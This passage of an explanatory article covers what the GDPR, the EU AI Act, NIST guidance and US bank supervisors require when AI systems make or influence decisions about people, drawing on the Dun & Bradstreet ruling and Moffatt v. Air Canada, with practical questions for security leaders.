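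The Vienna court was also worried that a company could give a false explanation if the customer could not check it. The Court of Justice only partly addressed this. CK has a separate right to see her personal data, including the credit profile itself, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain any difference between the result it gave her and the result of the real profiling. But a short explanation is harder to verify than a formula, so a company should keep the inputs, the model version and the result so that an expert could confirm the explanation if a court asked.

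### Trade secrets

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Dun & Bradstreet therefore could not settle the dispute by calling its method secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

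Security teams have another reason for secrecy, because an explanation can help attackers avoid detection. If an honest customer learns that her account would have stayed open had she logged in from her usual country, she can prove that she was on holiday, but a thief could use the same information to choose a server in that country next time. The judgment does not address this problem. A detection rule may qualify as a trade secret if it is valuable because it is secret and the company takes reasonable steps to protect it, but even then the company cannot decide on its own to tell the customer nothing.

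After the ruling, the national court still had to decide CK's case, because the Court of Justice only interprets the law (court press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). By then, more than five years had passed since the first Austrian court found in her favour. In March, the Austrian authority sent a circular alerting the trade association for financial service providers to the judgment (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

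### When the GDPR rule covers a security tool

The judgment concerns decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are those based solely on automated processing of someone's personal data that have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. Much of the AI that security teams use makes no such decision. For example, nobody is entitled to an explanation under this rule when a malware detector quarantines a file. A website that asks a visitor for a second login code uses personal data, but the inconvenience is probably too small to count as a significant effect.

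A bank's fraud system is more likely to qualify. If it locks a customer's account on Friday evening and nobody looks at the case until Monday, the customer may have no money for the weekend. An employee's review on Monday may provide the human intervention that Article 22 often requires, but the decision on Friday was still automatic. The bank would also need a legal basis for deciding automatically: necessity for a contract, authorisation by law, or the customer's explicit consent.

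Insider risk tools, which score employees on how likely they are to steal data or cause other harm, are harder to classify. If a high score only starts an investigation, and a manager then reads the logs, hears the employee's account and decides what to do, the decision is probably not solely automated. If the manager suspends everyone who scores above 80, the decision is probably solely automated, even though a person signs the letter.

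An earlier judgment makes it risky to rely on that signature. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores a company's customers or staff might owe them an explanation, as Dun & Bradstreet did. A vendor that only processes data on the company's instructions is in a different position. Since reviewers often follow a system's wrong advice, a company that says its managers make the real decision should be able to show cases in which they disagreed with the score.

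Even when Article 22 does not apply, an employee can ask for a copy of their personal data. In CK's case, the court treated a company-generated profile as something the person it described could request. A security team should therefore assume that employees may one day read their risk scores, although the rights of others, such as a colleague who reported a suspicion, may limit what they see.

### What the EU AI Act adds

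The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, including some in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Four of the Act's articles relate to explanation and monitoring.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider, usually the vendor | Make the system transparent enough for customers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that state its accuracy and known limits |
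| 14 | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it |
| 26 | The deployer, meaning the organisation using it | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months |
| 86 | The deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision about a person and the main elements of that decision |

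None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy. The Act requires an "appropriate" level, and the vendor must declare that level. Article 13 does not require the vendor to explain every output, but the instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide such explanations. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but judging by the trials with analysts and doctors, awareness alone may not help much.

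Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made on the basis of the system's output. It is narrower in other ways. It applies only to systems on the Annex III list, except those for critical infrastructure, and only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

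Most security tools fall outside the high-risk list. The Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the "safety components" of critical infrastructure, and the credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The main exception is probably insider risk scoring, because the employment category includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A vendor would find it harder to argue that it designed the tool to find stolen data, not to judge staff, if its brochure shows managers a ranking of employees or a customer uses the scores for disciplinary decisions. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

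The table applies both rights to four hypothetical cases. The answers are only likely ones, since a court would need more facts.

| Case | Explanation under the GDPR rule? | Explanation under Article 86? |
|---|---|---|
| A malware detector quarantines a file | No | No |
| A website asks for a second login code | Probably not | No |
| A fraud system locks an account for a weekend | Probably | Probably not |
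| A manager dismisses an employee after investigating a high risk score | Probably not | Probably |

### Which dates moved

An amendment known as the AI Omnibus postponed most of the high-risk duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July and moved the start date for the uses in Annex III, including employment, to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to both the Review and the law firm Garrigues. A system already on the market when the duties for its category begin will generally be exempt until somebody significantly changes its design.

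It is less clear when Article 86 applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. Arguably, then, the right to an explanation already exists. But that right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in Chapter III, so the delay may affect it too. A company that scores employees should get legal advice now rather than assume it has until December 2027, and the GDPR already applies in any case.

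### What NIST asks for

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST asks organisations to run realistic accuracy tests, monitor the system in operation, explain and document the model, and interpret its output in context. It defines explainability as how a system reached a decision, and interpretability as what the decision means to the person using it. A SHAP chart helps with explainability but not with interpretability.

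The 2024 generative AI profile applies the framework to systems such as language models. It recommends checking the sources and citations in a system's output both before release and during use, which would have caught EY's source table. It also warns against judging a system by anecdotes or a few narrow tests.

NIST has not finished its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues published a preliminary draft in December 2025. According to NIST's announcement, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attacks that use AI. In mid-November 2026, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", a term that some US agencies now use for AI in general.) A vendor that claims to follow the profile is therefore claiming to follow a draft,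 and should say which version.

None of this guidance specifies an acceptable error rate. NIST's 2023 framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. That is reasonable, because a miss rate that is acceptable for spam might be disastrous for payment fraud. But a vendor can therefore truthfully claim to follow the framework while selling a detector that misses half of all attacks.

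### What US bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors have long expected banks to test the models they use for lending and other purposes. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaces guidance from 2011. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and most older kinds of AI, so it could apply to a classifier that scores payments for fraud.

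The supervisors advise banks to compare a model's outputs with what happened and to keep monitoring the model as customers, products and markets change. They also recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent of the model's developers and have enough influence to get the model changed. If a model's underlying theory is hard to assess, a bank can use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. Comparison may be more useful for a security team, since two simple rules would have beaten every triage agent in the test described earlier.

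The same principles apply to vendor products. Even if a vendor refuses to reveal its code or data, the bank should understand the product's design, the data used to develop it and its performance, and check that it remains accurate. The guidance refers to performance thresholds that the bank has set, and gives none of its own. It is not enforceable, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices.

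The April guidance does not cover generative AI or agents. It might therefore cover a bank's older fraud classifier, but it does not cover a new agent that closes fraud alerts. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative AI and agents.

In November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend more on the possible consequences of a failure than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also consider whether a bank can explain or trace a system's outputs, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And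 Agentic Systems* (2026). The law firm adds that the framework has no compulsory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each level of risk.

For agents, the OCC seems more interested in records than in the model's own account of its reasons. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* mentions records sufficient to reconstruct significant actions, and procedures for suspending a system and reversing harmful actions. The framework creates no new requirements, but supervisors may already be asking about these matters. Reuters reported in October that US supervisors were asking banks whether they could track and audit their agents' decisions (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026). The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment.

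| Guidance | Accuracy | Monitoring | Explanation | Required error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Realistic tests; check citations | Continue after release | Document the model and interpret its output in context | None |
| Federal Reserve, April 2026 | Compare outputs with real outcomes | Continue as conditions change | Interpretability measures or comparison with other models | Set by the bank |
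| OCC, November 2026 | Testing in proportion to the consequences | Performance monitoring | Ability to explain or trace outputs | None |

### Who pays for a false statement

A company may also have to compensate people who rely on false information from its AI system. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told a passenger that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, although another page on the site said he could not. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and the chatbot may not have been a language model, since the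 conversation took place in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. But a bank could face a similar claim if its assistant assured a customer that a fraudulent text message was genuine, so it should check beforehand whether its vendor contract covers such losses.

### What a leader could have asked

A security leader could ask what explanation the company would send if a customer or employee challenged an automated decision tomorrow, and how the company would know that explanation was true.

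The team should start with a list of its systems that make or influence decisions about people, and a lawyer's view of which rules apply to each. For any decision, it should be able to state the facts the system used and at least one change that would have altered the result, and show that someone confirmed this by rerunning the same version of the system. The reply to the person affected should be short enough for them to understand and name someone with the authority to reverse the decision. If the vendor holds the necessary information, the contract should require it to help within the legal deadline and set out how it would give confidential details to an authority or court.

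Telling CK that the vendor's algorithm is confidential would not have been enough. Following NIST's framework is worthwhile, but the leader still needs to know what error rate the company has decided to accept and who made that decision. Saying that a manager makes the final decision is useful only if the company can show what the manager looked at besides the score.
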